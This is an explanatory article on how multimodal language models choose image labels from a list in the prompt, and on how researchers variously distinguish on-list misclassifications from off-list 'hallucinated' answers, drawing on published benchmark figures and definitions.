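# Telling Misclassification from Hallucination When a Multimodal Model Must Choose from a List of Labels

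## How a multimodal model chooses a label from a list

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Qwen team's Qwen3-VL are examples. One use for these models is image classification, which means assigning a picture to one of a set of categories. A common way to do this is to send the picture with a prompt that lists all the permitted labels and asks for exactly one. This is a closed-list task (papers say "closed-world"), and a model can fail at it in two ways that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish.

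Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a suspension bridge and must choose from four labels: "suspension bridge", "steel arch bridge", "viaduct" and "pier". The correct answer is "suspension bridge". The answer "steel arch bridge" is an on-list error, because the label is permitted but wrong for this image. The answer "Brooklyn bridge" is an off-list answer, because it matches none of the four labels, even though the Brooklyn Bridge is a suspension bridge. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, recorded both mistakes on two photographs of suspension bridges, "steel arch bridge" from GPT-4o on one and "Brooklyn bridge" from Qwen3-VL on the other. Many papers call off-list answers hallucinations, though their definitions of the word differ.

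Older image classifiers never produce an off-list answer, and the reason lies in how they compute their output.

### Classifiers that cannot leave their list

A conventional classifier has one output per class. A neural network condenses the picture into a vector of numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into a score for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ classes into probabilities:

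$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the four bridge labels get scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, and the program returns the label with the highest probability. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes training as adjusting the network to reduce $-\log p$ for the correct class over a large set of labelled images.

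This classifier cannot answer "Brooklyn bridge", because it divides all of its probability among the $K$ labels and returns the most probable one. Given a photograph of a giraffe, it will still return a bridge, a viaduct or a pier. When Kisel's team relabelled 31,250 images from a standard test set, they found 1,345 (4.3 percent) that showed nothing from any of its 1,000 classes. A conventional classifier gives each of those images a label anyway. For the photograph that GPT-4o called a steel arch bridge, three conventional classifiers all answered "pier", which is on the list but is arguably a worse answer.

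CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, loosened one part of this design. Its list is not built into the network, so a user can supply any labels at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, to predict which captions belong to which pictures. The text network turns a phrase into a text embedding, a vector placed so that phrases with related meanings tend to lie near each other. The image network places pictures in the same space. To classify, one writes each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", computes its embedding $v_k$, and measures the cosine of the angle between $v_k$ and the image's embedding $u$. Softmax does the rest:

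$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{s \cos(u, v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s \cos(u, v_j)}}$$

Here $s$ is a scale factor that the model learns in training. Radford's team capped it at 100, and at that value a difference of 0.01 in cosine makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as another. The label embeddings replace a conventional classifier's final layer, so the list can change without retraining. The sum includes only the $K$ labels supplied, so CLIP can match the bridge to "Brooklyn bridge" only if that label is on the list.

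### A model that writes its answer

Most multimodal models contain an image encoder related to CLIP's but use its output differently. Usually, the encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, a small network called a projector converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL's encoder is SigLIP-2, a later model in the CLIP line. Its projector is a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of image vectors into one, and its language model comes from the Qwen3 series. Some newer models have no separate encoder, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) gives Gemma 4 12B Unified as an example. These models also write their answers with a language model, so what follows applies to them too.

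A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again. So there is still a softmax, but it ranges over the vocabulary, and the labels have no outputs of their own. A label is just one of the strings that the model might happen to write. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, each computed given the tokens before it:

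$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The last token should be the end-of-answer marker, because otherwise "suspension bridge" and "suspension bridge at dusk" would count as the same reply. Suppose "suspension" has probability 0.75 as the first token, "bridge" has 0.97 after it, and the end marker has 0.96 after that. The whole label has a probability of about 0.70.

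Where does the list come in? Only in the prompt. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, put this neatly by treating the model as a function from an image and a text query to a text. Supplying a closed list changes the query and leaves the set of possible outputs exactly as it was. The effect on the probabilities can still be large. These invented figures for the bridge photograph show the kind of shift to expect:

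| Answer | Probability without the list | Probability with the list |
|---|---|---|
| suspension bridge | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| steel arch bridge | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Brooklyn bridge | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| everything else | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The list pushes "Brooklyn bridge" down from 0.30 to 0.05, but it cannot push it to zero. The labels in the prompt are input like any other input. They alter the scores, the scores remain finite numbers, and $e^z$ is positive for every finite $z$. Every token therefore keeps some probability at every step, and so does every string that one can build from tokens. (A computer may round a very small probability down to zero, but that depends on the score and not on whether the token belongs to a permitted label.)

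Training also discourages probabilities near zero. The penalty for a word in the training text is $-\log P$, which grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero, so a model does better if it gives every word at least a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore treats a language model's output as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution that adds a little probability to every word.

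Many systems set the probability of some tokens to zero when they generate text, but doing this by probability alone does not restrict answers to the list. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$. In an example from Hewitt's paper, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so a threshold of 0.95 removes every other continuation, including the acceptable "was". Top-p sampling can remove a permitted label in the same way while keeping an off-list answer. Always taking the most probable token doesn't prevent off-list answers either, because on some images that token begins one. Ruling them out requires a separate mechanism, constrained decoding, which blocks every token that cannot lead to a permitted label.

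*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) contrasts language models with human test-takers, who select from the options in front of them. One of its questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. Holtzman's team worked with text-only models and scored each option as a continuation of the question, so their experiments do not measure how reliably a multimodal model keeps to a list in its prompt. Kisel's experiments tested this by putting all 1,000 labels in the prompt with an instruction to use only those, and four models gave answers that were not on the list for between 0.9 and 26.8 percent of images.

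### Three ways of asking

Those 1,000 labels come from ImageNet-1k, the dataset that most work of this kind uses. Its classes range from dog breeds to kinds of bridge, and its validation set has 50,000 images, each with one official label. That label counts as the correct answer even when the image shows several things. Researchers test multimodal models on ImageNet images in three ways, and the choice of method greatly affects the score.

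Researchers can give the model no list, a setup that papers call "open-world". Conti's team asked "What type of object is in this image?" and let the model answer freely. Without a list in the prompt, no answer can be off-list, but someone still has to decide whether "sofa" counts as "couch". Kisel's team handled this by embedding each answer and choosing the class name with the nearest embedding.

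Researchers can offer a few lettered options, usually four, and ask for the letter. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used 26, one for each letter of the alphabet, with the correct label at a random position among 25 randomly chosen wrong ones. A model can still give an answer that isn't on the list, but Kisel's team saw no such answers. This format makes the test easier. A model that mistakes a bridge for the Brooklyn Bridge can't give that answer if it isn't an option, and if the other three options are a teapot, a trombone and a beagle, it will pick the right letter anyway.

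Researchers can also put the full list in the prompt, which comes closest to what a conventional classifier does. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, noted that most public models of the time accepted only about 4,000 tokens, too few for 1,000 class names. Most of the models in Kisel's study had room for the whole list. This is the format in which off-list answers are frequent.

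On the same 625 images, GPT-4o agreed with the official label 99.6 percent of the time when it had four options and the wrong ones were random, 90.7 percent when the wrong options were labels that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 percent when it had the full list. Comparisons between papers can mislead for the same reason. Qwen2-VL, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 97.4 percent on ImageNet in Liu's 26-option format. Its much larger successor, Qwen3-VL, scored 63.9 percent with the full list in Kisel's study, even though the classes selected left out most of the hard-to-identify wild animals. These scores don't show that the newer model is worse at recognising objects.

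Including the full list in the prompt does not always improve accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 31,250 images rose from 70.9 percent without a list to 75.4 percent with the full list, but the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, fell from 62.0 percent to 43.4 percent. Part of that drop comes from off-list answers, all of which count as wrong when the list is in the prompt.

### Why a user should count the two errors separately

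Accuracy with the full list doesn't distinguish on-list errors from off-list answers, but Kisel's figures make it possible to separate them. The last column of the table below is the off-list rate divided by the total error rate against the official labels.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Off-list answers (% of images) | Off-list share of all errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 5.3 | 21 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
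| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 10.5 | 29 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 26.8 | 47 |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the newest models. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, in the middle two rows, have almost the same accuracy but differ in their errors. Nearly all of InternVL3.5's errors are wrong labels from the list, while more than a quarter of Qwen3-VL's are answers that are not on the list.

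The two errors need different fixes. If a model keeps choosing the wrong permitted label, and the answer key is sound, the fix has to improve how the model gets from picture to name. More training on classification data can do this. Zhang's team trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5, an earlier open model, on ImageNet's labelled images, and the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 22.8 to 85.7 percent. Off-list answers can often be fixed without changing the model, by adding a missing name to the list, blocking off-list tokens, or replacing each off-list answer with the permitted label whose text embedding is closest. In Kisel's study, that last step alone raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4 to 52.7 percent, but InternVL3.5 gained only 0.2 points.

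Some answers need both repairs because they are off the list and also wrong. Kisel's team showed GPT-4o a photograph officially labeled "breakwater" that shows an albatross, and the model answered "seagull". ImageNet has a class for albatrosses but none for seagulls. Adding "seagull" to the list would make the answer a valid choice, but it would still name the wrong bird.

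## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Most researchers would call that "seagull" a hallucination, but for different reasons. Kisel and colleagues would count it because "seagull" is not a permitted label, while others would count it because the bird is an albatross. These two criteria give opposite results on other photographs. "Steel arch bridge" was wrong but on the list, so it is a hallucination only by the second criterion. Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens" for a photograph officially labelled "lens cap". That answer is a hallucination only by the first criterion, because it was off the list but the lens dominates the picture. A claim that a model hallucinates on 10 percent of images therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion the researchers used.

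### Where the word comes from

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception with no external cause. Computer-vision researchers first used the word in a positive sense, around 2000, for programs that fill in plausible detail when they enlarge a blurred face. It later came to mean an unwanted fabrication. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define hallucination in text as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which they regard as the standard definition.

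Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types, and both names recur in work on images. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of the survey's examples, a model summarizing an article about Covid-19 vaccines adds that China has already started clinical trials. The article has nothing about China, so a reader can't use it to check the claim. The claim may well be true, and Ji and colleagues point out that such additions are sometimes helpful.

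For a caption, the source is the picture. The survey uses a photograph of a chest of drawers as its example. A caption that puts a mirror on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination, because the picture shows no mirror there. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is extrinsic, because the picture doesn't show what is inside. The intrinsic type covers "incorrect" objects as well as non-existent ones, so by that wording a model that reads a handwritten 0 as an 8 has hallucinated.

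Not every field defines hallucination this way. According to the same survey, most machine-translation researchers use the word only for output that has lost all connection with the source sentence, and they had not yet agreed on how to separate hallucinations from ordinary translation errors. Image classification also lacks an agreed boundary between the two.

### The EMT framework and its examples

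Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to distinguish misclassification from hallucination in classification tasks in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their framework, EMT ("Evaluating MulTimodality"), shows a model a picture and asks for a single label from a list in the prompt. GPT-3.5 then judges whether the answer matches the official label. They tested four open models on handwritten digits (MNIST), tiny photographs in ten or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and 100 classes from ImageNet (*mini*Imagenet). When they read the answers, they sorted the failures into incorrect predictions, intrinsic hallucinations and extrinsic hallucinations, taking the last two terms from Ji's survey.

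Their example of an incorrect prediction is a 0 that LLaVA read as an 8, and few people would dispute that label. It is a misclassification because the answer is one of the ten permitted digits, the shapes are similar, and any digit classifier can make the same mistake.

The intrinsic hallucination came from a model called LENS, which answered a CIFAR-10 picture with "airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse," and stopped on the comma. Those are the first eight of the ten permitted labels, in the prompt's order, so the model was probably copying its prompt. Zhai and colleagues call the answer a hallucination because the prompt had asked for a single object. But breaking that instruction is different from making a false statement about the picture. It seems more natural to treat the answer as a failure to follow the format than as a claim that the picture contains all eight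 objects, though that claim would surely be false.

The example of extrinsic hallucination is InstructBLIP's answer to a CIFAR-100 picture labeled "aquarium fish". The model wrote "a picture of a fish in a tank", which also breaks the format but appears to be true as a description. Zhai's team objects that the extra descriptors go beyond what the prompt requested and are hard to verify. The first objection is right, but the second is difficult to accept when the official label implies the tank.

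The scheme doesn't specify what the source is, and neither the picture nor the instruction fits all three of the paper's classifications. If the source is the picture, as in Ji's treatment of captions, the 8 contradicts it and should be an intrinsic hallucination, while the fish in the tank agrees with it and should not be a hallucination at all. If the source is the instruction, the 8 obeys it and is not a hallucination, and LENS's string is an intrinsic hallucination, both as the paper says. But the fish in the tank breaks the same instruction, so it should also be intrinsic, and the paper classifies it as extrinsic.

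The paper's appendix has a section headed "Hallucinated Outputs" that mixes still more kinds of answer:

- Another model, Otter, answered "5." for a 5 and "Number 4." for a 4. Both are correct apart from the formatting.
- Otter also answered "2." for an 8, and LLaVA answered that an airplane was a frog. These are wrong labels of the sort that the main text calls incorrect predictions.
- LENS answered "bird" for an orchid, a dolphin, a mushroom, a girl and a boy. CIFAR-100 has no class called "bird".
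- InstructBLIP, shown an African hunting dog, described a dog in front of a forest "with a sign that says walker hound".

Walker hound is another of the *mini*Imagenet labels, so the model seems to have taken a phrase from its prompt and put it on a sign in the scene. Assuming the photograph has no such sign, this is the clearest hallucination in the collection, and the closest to what a psychologist would mean by the word. Zhai and colleagues call the answer "dog" for an African hunting dog a hallucination when it comes from a model they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but they admit in their discussion that it is hard to decide whether "dog" should count as correct.

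### How later surveys and protocols define it

Later work on multimodal models mostly treats the picture as the source, and many papers count every wrongly named object as a hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and either its input or established knowledge of the world. It defines a "category hallucination" as an error in object classification, such as describing apples as peaches. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats object recognition errors as "perceptual hallucinations".

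This usage can give similar errors different names. In one ImageNet photograph, Kisel's annotators found a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both answered "scuba diver", while two conventional classifiers, EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02, answered "snorkel". All four named something the annotators had not found. Under the surveys' definition, the first two answers are hallucinations, but people ordinarily call the other two misclassifications, and nothing about the answers themselves explains the difference.

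Some definitions of hallucination also include failures to follow instructions. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for text-only models, describes a scheme from an earlier survey that counts both inconsistency with the user's instruction and contradiction of the facts as forms of hallucination. In a closed-list task, that scheme would cover every off-list answer and every on-list error, so "hallucination" would mean the same as "failure". The benchmark's own definitions are narrower, but they redefine Ji's term "extrinsic hallucination" as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, which means that two papers can use the term for different things.

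Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) draw a finer division in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, for which they built a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images and had people mark the hallucinated passages. They define hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support, and they separate inventions, which are things absent from the image, from mischaracterizations, which are things present but wrongly described. Misread text and wrong counts have their own categories. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports on a competition in detecting hallucinations, also separates inventions from mischaracterizations. Both count as hallucinations in this work, but one could keep the word for inventions and call the rest misclassification. The walker hound sign would then be a hallucination, while describing the apples as peaches would be a misclassification.

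The division between invented and mischaracterized objects works much better on sentences than on labels. GPT-4o's "seagull" could be an invented seagull or a mischaracterized albatross. In a full description, the surrounding words might show that the model was talking about the bird on the breakwater, but a bare label has no surrounding words. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) summarises a benchmark, HallusionBench, that divides failures by cause instead. In a "language hallucination", the model's learned expectations override the picture, and in a "visual illusion", the model misinterprets what it sees. That is close to the distinction between hallucination and misclassification, but we can't tell which of them occurred from one answer to one image. Finding out takes further experiments, such as changing the image.

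The clearest statement that error and hallucination differ comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested several models on aerial and satellite images in *Seeing Clearly without Training*. They put 371 questions to the models, required each model to write out its reasoning, and asked three other models to judge whether the reasoning or the answer contained anything that the image did not support. Their instructions to the judges include this sentence: "An incorrect answer alone does NOT necessarily imply hallucination." The rule is sensible, but it exempts less than it seems to, because the same instructions make it a hallucination to claim an object or category that the image does not support, and a wrong label is normally such a claim. In a closed-list task, the rule would mainly exempt abstentions and answers that are wrong only because the answer key is wrong.

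Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination, and that an abstention such as "I don't know" is not one because it warns the reader. They examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. Mickus and colleagues take the same view as Kim and told their annotators not to mark phrases such as "it looks like". A test that only checks whether an answer is on the list would still count "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it is not a permitted label.

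### Separating the list from the image

Much of this disagreement disappears if one asks two things about every answer and keeps the results apart. Is the answer on the list? Does the image support it? Either can be true without the other, which gives four cells:

| | The image supports the answer | The image does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | "suspension bridge" for a suspension bridge | "8" for a handwritten 0 |
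| **Off the list** | "a picture of a fish in a tank" for an aquarium fish | "bird" for an orchid |

Nobody calls the top-left cell a hallucination. The other three divide the authors as follows:

| Usage | "8" for a 0 | "a fish in a tank" | "bird" for an orchid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisel and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Zhai and colleagues, main categories | no | yes | yes |
| Ji and colleagues, for captions | yes | no | yes |
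| Chen and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Mickus and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | usually | no | yes |

The rows fall into two groups. Kisel's and Zhai's teams in effect apply a list test, and the rest apply an image test. Both tests give the same result for the orchid and opposite results for the other two answers. Their counts can differ widely. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are on the list and supported by the image, 200 are on the list and unsupported, 60 are off the list and supported, and 40 are off the list and unsupported. The list test counts the 100 off-list answers as hallucinations, while the image test counts the 240 unsupported answers. Only 40 answers are hallucinations under both tests.

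Some answers don't fit neatly into any cell. "I don't know" is off the list but makes no claim about the image, so it needs its own category. LENS's string of eight labels is not on the list, though each label in it is, and it is debatable whether the string makes a claim at all. "Dog" for an African hunting dog is true but less specific than the label.

"Brooklyn bridge" is harder to classify. If the photograph shows the Brooklyn Bridge, the image supports the answer. If it shows another suspension bridge, the answer has the right type of bridge but the wrong name. Chen and colleagues would class that as an error of world knowledge, like their example of a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. If nobody can tell from the photograph which bridge it is, the answer is extrinsic in Ji's sense. Mickus's annotators had instructions to treat a factual claim as a hallucination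 if they couldn't verify it from the image. Other evaluators might reasonably decide not to count such claims as hallucinations, but they need to set the rule before they start scoring.

An image can also support an answer that doesn't match the answer key. If a model answered "albatross" for the breakwater photograph, its answer would be on the list and true of the picture, but it would still count as an error because it differs from the official label.

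### What the list test buys, and what it misses

The main advantage of the list test is that a computer can run it. Kisel's team converts the answer and the class names to lowercase and checks whether they match exactly. Anyone with the same answers and the same list will get the same count, with almost no effort. The test also measures whether an answer is usable, which matters to users. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 folders can't use the answer "camera lens" if no folder has that name, however good the description.

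The result depends on both the matching rule and the list of labels. Under exact matching, Otter's "5." is off-list because of the full stop. A looser rule that accepted any answer containing a permitted label would count "Number 4." as on-list. But CIFAR-100 has a class called "tank", meaning the armoured vehicle, so the same rule would count "a picture of a fish in a tank" as an on-list error. If "seagull" were added to the list, GPT-4o's answer would no longer count as a hallucination.

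Counting off-list answers as hallucinations is most misleading for the 1,345 photographs that show nothing from the list, because only an off-list answer could be true of them. LLaVA-OneVision went off the list on 42.5 percent of these photographs, compared with 26.8 percent of all images, and GPT-4o did so on 16.4 percent, compared with 5.3 percent. Kisel and colleagues describe this as the category with the highest hallucination rate. Judged against the image, however, the answers certain to be wrong are the on-list ones, which GPT-4o gave for the other 83.6 percent. Its prompt demanded a label from the list, so those answers were as much a result of following instructions as of error. When Kisel's team scores accuracy against its own new labels, it counts any answer to these photographs as correct, so the same off-list answer can count as correct in the accuracy figure and as a hallucination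 in the off-list figure.

The list test also never counts an on-list error as a hallucination. InternVL3.5 hardly ever hallucinates by this test, although on about 35 percent of images it gave a permitted label that disagreed with the official one. Some of those disagreements come from errors in the answer key and many are ordinary misclassifications, but the test can't show whether any are answers with no basis in the picture. "Off-list rate" is therefore a better name than "hallucination rate" for what the test measures.

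### What the image test buys, and what it costs

The image test is closer to what the word means, both in psychology and in everyday use. It clears the fish in the tank, and it catches a baseless answer even if the answer happens to be a permitted label. The difficulty is that somebody has to look at the picture. For their 20,000 answers in four languages, Mickus and colleagues hired about 12 annotators per language at around €15 an hour. Each worked through some 1,250 items over a month, so that every answer got three judgements. Even then people differ. In an example that the paper prints, a model had described a black sheep as grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked an invention, but one marked the entire reply and the other two marked only parts of it. (Short labels would at least spare annotators the question of where a hallucination begins and ends.)

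Using models as judges is cheaper but introduces another source of error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared their three judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 100 answers. The table gives the percentage of matching verdicts and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with humans (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
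| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-max | 75 | 0.50 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 67 | 0.32 |

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Among the eight models the study compared before applying its own method for reducing hallucinations, LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest hallucination rate according to Gemini-3-pro, at 66.6 percent, and the lowest according to GPT-5.2, at 48.5 percent. These judges date from late 2025 and had to assess whole chains of reasoning about aerial images, which is harder than checking whether a photograph contains an albatross. Newer judges with an easier task may well do better, but the result is still a good reason to compare any judge's verdicts with human ones before relying on it.

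A less laborious version of the image test works only for some answers. If annotators have recorded every listed object in each photograph, as Kisel's team tried to do, a computer can check an on-list answer against their record. It can't check "camera lens", because the annotators recorded only ImageNet classes. CHAIR, an older measure of hallucination in captions, has the same limitation. It compares any of 80 kinds of object named in a caption with the objects known to be in the picture, and Ji and colleagues note that this dependence on a fixed list keeps it from generalising.

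The image test takes little work for on-list answers, given a thorough answer key, but much more for off-list ones. That suggests running the list test on every answer, checking the on-list answers against the key, and having people review the off-list answers or a random sample of them. Reviewing all the off-list answers is often manageable. On Kisel's 31,250 images, GPT-4o gave about 1,650 off-list answers and InternVL3.5 fewer than 300. LLaVA-OneVision gave more than 8,000, so reviewers would have to use a sample.

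## Why models answer outside the list

Any multimodal model can answer outside the list, because a list in the prompt makes other strings less likely but doesn't rule them out. Some models do it much more often than others. Given the same images and the same 1,000 labels, LLaVA-OneVision answered outside the list 26.8 percent of the time and InternVL3.5 only 0.9 percent. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters to InternVL3.5's 38 billion and answered outside the list about twelve times as often.

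Text-only language models also answer outside the list. *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?* (2025) tested them on assigning each member of a network to a category, and sorted the invalid outputs into misspelled labels, categories that don't exist, and text that a program can't parse. So the problem probably comes partly from how language models write labels, whatever the input.

Researchers have evidence on four possible causes of answers outside the list. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning on other labels and for sending several images at once, because researchers changed each of these alone and saw the answers change. The evidence that long lists contribute is weaker than it looks, and the role of names learned in training is mostly inferred.

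### Long lists

Kisel and colleagues state that off-list answers become more frequent as the list grows. They saw none in their four-option test and attribute this to the small number of candidates. But they did not test any list length between 4 and 1,000, and their two tests also used different answer formats. The 1,000-label test asked for a name, which a model can misspell, shorten or replace with a synonym, while the four-option test asked only for a letter.

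Another of their experiments suggests that this difference matters a great deal. They numbered the 1,000 classes, starting with 0 for "tench", and asked for the number instead of the name. The table shows the results on 625 images.

| Model | Off-list answers, names | Off-list answers, numbers | Accuracy, names (%) | Accuracy, numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 168 | 0 | 42.6 | 7.7 |
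| Qwen3-VL | 61 | 0 | 64.2 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 6 | 6 | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Three of the four models stopped giving off-list answers even though the list had as many classes as before, so a long list is not enough to cause such answers. If length does contribute, it seems to do so mainly when the model has to write out a name.

Asking for numbers is not a good remedy. It removed LLaVA-OneVision's 168 off-list answers but increased its total errors from about 359 to 577. Every whole number from 0 to 999 is a permitted answer, so a model that matches a class to the wrong number makes an on-list error.

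Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of list length, because they kept label names in the prompt and varied their number. For each ImageNet picture, they drew 2, 5, 20 or 100 labels at random, always including the correct one.

| Labels in the prompt | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy (%) | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 92.3 | 99.2 |
| 20 | 82.0 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 92.7 |

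CLIP can only choose labels from its list, so its loss of 7 points shows how much harder the choice becomes with more candidates. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same CLIP model as its image encoder but lost almost 48 points, so longer lists must cause it some further trouble. Off-list answers could account for part of that, but the team only checked whether each answer contained the correct label and did not separate off-list answers from wrong choices on the list. The results are therefore good evidence that long lists hurt accuracy, but only indirect evidence that they cause off-list answers.

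The same experiment shows that a model can answer outside the list even when the list is short. BLIP2, an older model not trained to follow instructions, scored 14.3 percent with only two labels in the prompt. Random guessing between them would have scored 50 percent. If BLIP2 chose the right label at least as often as the wrong one, then at least 71 percent of its answers contained neither label.

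Something similar happens in text. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models that fill in a stretch of text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The task had four permitted labels. With 12 or more worked examples in the prompt, the variants of one model, Dream, never produced any of the four. When the researchers instead took the label the models preferred in a single pass, the answers were valid but mostly the same label. These models work differently from most multimodal models, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a list of four labels is short enough to prevent answers outside it.

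Two other reports on long lists are hard to interpret. In *Revisiting MLLMs*, Liu and colleagues put every class name in the prompt, which took more than 10,000 tokens. They observed that LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL often gave long answers with occasional hallucinations, but they published no counts and used lettered options for their main tests. *G2D* (2026), which proposes combining a CLIP-style classifier with a multimodal model, found that over 30 percent of Qwen3-VL's unconstrained outputs fell outside the valid labels on fine-grained datasets, whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as species of flower or models of car. *G2D* argues that long label sets fill the prompt with the names of rare classes, which makes even easy images harder to classify.

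The 30 percent figure is hard to explain by the length of the list. In Kisel's test, which had 1,000 labels, Qwen3-VL answered outside the list on only 10.5 percent of images. Common fine-grained datasets have far fewer labels, such as 102 in Flowers102 and 196 in StanfordCars. If *G2D* used datasets of that size, the shorter lists produced about three times as many off-list answers, and the kind of label probably matters more than the number. The two studies may also have used different prompts and different sizes of Qwen3-VL, so the comparison is only suggestive.

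A fair test would change only the number of labels in the prompt. It would use the same images, ask for a name every time, and count off-list answers with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels. The incorrect labels should include some that resemble the correct one, because randomly chosen labels make short lists unrealistically easy.

### Names learned in training

A model may also answer outside the list because its training has made some other name much more likely. Liu and colleagues report that, in a test without a list, LLaVA-OneVision tends to answer "person" when shown an ImageNet picture labeled "bikini". They attribute this to a preference for common categories in the training data. "Camera lens" and "Brooklyn bridge" could be answers of the same kind, though they came from a test where the list was supposed to prevent them.

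The most detailed evidence on this comes from Zhang and colleagues, but it concerns accuracy. They chose LLaVA-1.5 because its training data were public. They counted how often each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names appeared in those data and compared the counts with the model's accuracy on each class. Accuracy was 82.7 percent for names that appeared more than 10,000 times and 3.0 percent for names that appeared fewer than 10 times. The Spearman correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

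The team ran the same comparison on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, and found a correlation of −0.13. The encoder did no worse on the classes that were rare in LLaVA's training data, which suggests that those classes are not just harder to recognise. The correlation for LLaVA-1.5 disappeared (−0.02) after the team fine-tuned it on ImageNet, where the classes are about equally common.

Adding the missing names to the training data improves accuracy, which is better evidence than a correlation. Zhang's team trained LLaVA-1.5 on captions that mentioned the correct class in passing, and its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 92.0 percent on Flowers102 and from zero to 85.4 percent on StanfordCars. Training on plain questions and labels did only slightly better, at 97.6 and 90.4 percent. Liu and colleagues made a smaller change, adding about 49,000 food-related examples to LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction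 examples. In their 26-option test, accuracy rose by 6.1 points on ImageNet's food classes, where the new data supplied the relevant names, and by 3.3 points on the rest.

Zhang's team used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on another model's internal features, to test whether LLaVA-1.5 lacked information about rare classes or had it but didn't use it. They froze LLaVA-1.5, showed it ImageNet's training pictures, and averaged the features in its last layer. Then they trained a single linear layer to predict the class from those averages. On new pictures, the probe was right 77.1 percent of the time. LLaVA-1.5's own written answers were right 22.8 percent of the time, and scoring the probability of every class name raised that to 47.6 percent at best.

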